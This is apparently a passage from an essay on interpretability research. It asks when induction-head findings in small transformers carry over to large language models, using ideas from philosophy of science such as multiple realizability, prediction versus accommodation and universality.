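Block thinks Kim goes too far. The laws of nature limit what can do a given job, which Block calls the Disney Principle, after the films in which teacups can talk. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push different systems towards similar solutions. These processes select for how well something works rather than what it is made of, so Block expects more similarity in overall design than in the details.

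Training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the model makes them. The two induction circuits both find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it, and both use heads in two different layers. Results that follow from this shared design, such as the difficulty of induction for standard one-layer models, can reasonably carry over from one circuit to the other, but results that depend on which earlier head supplies the information can't.

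How much this matters in practice depends on how common the second circuit is. Most theorists treat multiple realizability as an empirical claim, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Olsson and colleagues reported only signs of the second circuit in GPT-2, and nobody has surveyed the circuits behind induction heads in large models.

### Which results were predictions

Explaining known results, which philosophers call accommodation, gives a hypothesis some support, but many people think predicting new results gives it more. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that the difference matters mainly because of overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through every point in a data set, including the errors, and then miss the next point. Someone can unknowingly overfit a hypothesis to data they have seen, but not to data that don't exist yet.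 If we can check directly that a hypothesis has few adjustable parts, it matters less whether the hypothesis or the data came first.

The main results about induction heads fall on both sides:

| Result | What came first | Type |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer models don't follow the usual scaling laws | The result, in 2020 | Accommodation |
| Models of up to 13 billion parameters form the heads as the token-loss difference jumps | The result, as far as anyone has documented | Accommodation |
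| The token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats at every size | The result, which surprised the researchers | Neither |
| Smeared keys let one-layer models improve | Unclear, since both appeared in the same paper | Probably a prediction, but about small models |
| Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo contain induction heads | The hypothesis | Successful prediction |
| The heads form early in Pythia's training | The hypothesis | Successful prediction, though only roughly |
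| Induction heads produce most few-shot learning in models above 1 billion parameters | The hypothesis | Failed prediction for a broad mix of tasks |

The successful predictions about later models are easy to overlook because nobody announced them as forecasts. But Olsson and colleagues published their definition and a hypothesis about transformers of any size in March 2022, before any of these models existed. Other laboratories trained the models for their own purposes, so nobody could have adjusted the hypothesis to fit them.

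These successes were also fairly predictable, because by 2022 researchers had already seen the heads in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Anthropic's models, and the later models were also transformers trained on similar text. The smeared-key experiment tested a riskier prediction, and the circuit had so few adjustable parts that researchers could not easily have explained away a failure. That experiment is the best evidence that they had understood the mechanism, though the later models are better evidence that it is widespread.

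### The universality hypothesis

Many projections of this kind rely on a more general idea called universality, that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it as a speculative idea about image-recognition networks in *Zoom In* (2020). One of their examples was neurons that respond to curves, which they had found in several networks. If universality holds, work on one model adds to knowledge about many. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with each model.

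Yin and Steinhardt write that their results challenge "strong versions" of the universality hypothesis, because the relative importance of the two types of head shifts with model size. Universality could mean only that the same components appear in different models, or also that their relative importance stays the same. Induction heads appeared in all twelve models in the study, which supports the weaker claim, but the ablations are evidence against the stronger one, at least for few-shot learning.

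Those models also differ in more than size. Function vector scores were especially high in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, whose heads have 256 and 128 dimensions, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. Scores were low in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, but also in Llama 2 7B, one of the two largest. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that 70 million parameters may be too few for function vector heads to emerge, and that Llama's architecture may explain its low scores. If they are right about Pythia 70M, someone who studied only that model could learn a lot about induction heads but miss the mechanism that matters more for few-shot learning in larger Pythia models.

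Universality, the tendency of different models to learn the same mechanisms, can support a search for known mechanisms in a large model. But the search may miss something important, because a larger model can keep an old mechanism and add a better one. For the same reason, showing that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning requires separate evidence at each size, beyond evidence that the heads are present.

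### Conditions for a successful projection

Five features of induction heads might explain why the projection from small models to large ones succeeded where it did. Looking for these features after the fact risks overfitting. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and researchers have followed only a handful of mechanisms across model sizes. Many different rules would fit so few cases, so each feature needs some support beyond its agreement with the induction-head case.

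A small model's mechanism is better evidence about a large one when the architecture leaves few other ways to do the job. A standard transformer can do induction easily with two heads in different layers, and every large transformer has these parts. Experiments support this condition by showing that one layer is enough when smeared keys or Mamba's convolutions supply information about the previous token. Results on modular addition also support it, because small networks can solve that task by at least two methods and don't all learn the same one. Even when there are few alternatives, a model may still use one. When researchers penalised the usual attention pattern, a model learned to copy in another way. Because the condition depends on the architecture, it is a poor guide to hybrid models.

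*The data reward the mechanism at every size.* This has the best support of the five, because researchers changed the reward and measured the effect on the heads. When HAPAX removed most of the benefit of copying, few strong induction heads formed in models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. Adding or removing repetitive text also changed when the heads formed in smaller models. The reward has to persist at every size because a large model can memorise many facts that a small one can't, so a mechanism that compensates for poor memory might fade as models grow. Copying an unfamiliar name remains useful however many facts a model has memorised. Sums modulo 113 are rare in ordinary text, so there was little reason to expect the complete toy circuit in a large language model.

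*The mechanism forms early.* If models of all sizes begin by learning the same common patterns, the mechanisms they learn first should be the most similar. Consistent with this, previous-token heads and successor heads also form early in Pythia models of various sizes. However, function vector heads form late and still appear in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Xu also found that induction heads that form early don't always keep their function. Early formation may simply be a sign that a mechanism is very useful for predicting the training data. So far, it is consistent with induction heads carrying over to large models but doesn't explain why they do.

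*A test works at any size.* The random-token test needs no labels and no knowledge of the weights, so it works on a model with 70 million parameters or 66 billion. Such a test makes a projection easy to check. The evidence supports having one as a condition for knowing that a projection has succeeded, but there is no reason to think that it makes success more likely. It can also distort the record, because the mechanisms that researchers find in many models are the ones with convenient tests.

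A small model's mechanism is better evidence about a large one when the claim about its function is narrow. Induction heads still copy in large models, but the claim that they produce most few-shot learning did not hold up on a broad mix of tasks. The evidence for successor heads and the name-picking circuit is also stronger for their narrow jobs than for anything wider. This is partly because a narrower claim has fewer ways to be wrong. But a broad ability such as few-shot learning also covers many tasks, and each one gives a larger model another opportunity to find a better method. Repeating a random string leaves much less room for improvement, because the only useful information is where the earlier copy was and what followed it.

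Only the conditions about architecture and data are much help in predicting whether a model that hasn't been trained yet will have a mechanism, since its developers choose both before training begins. To test these two conditions, someone would have to pick a mechanism other than induction, use them to predict whether a planned model will have it, and publish the prediction before training starts.
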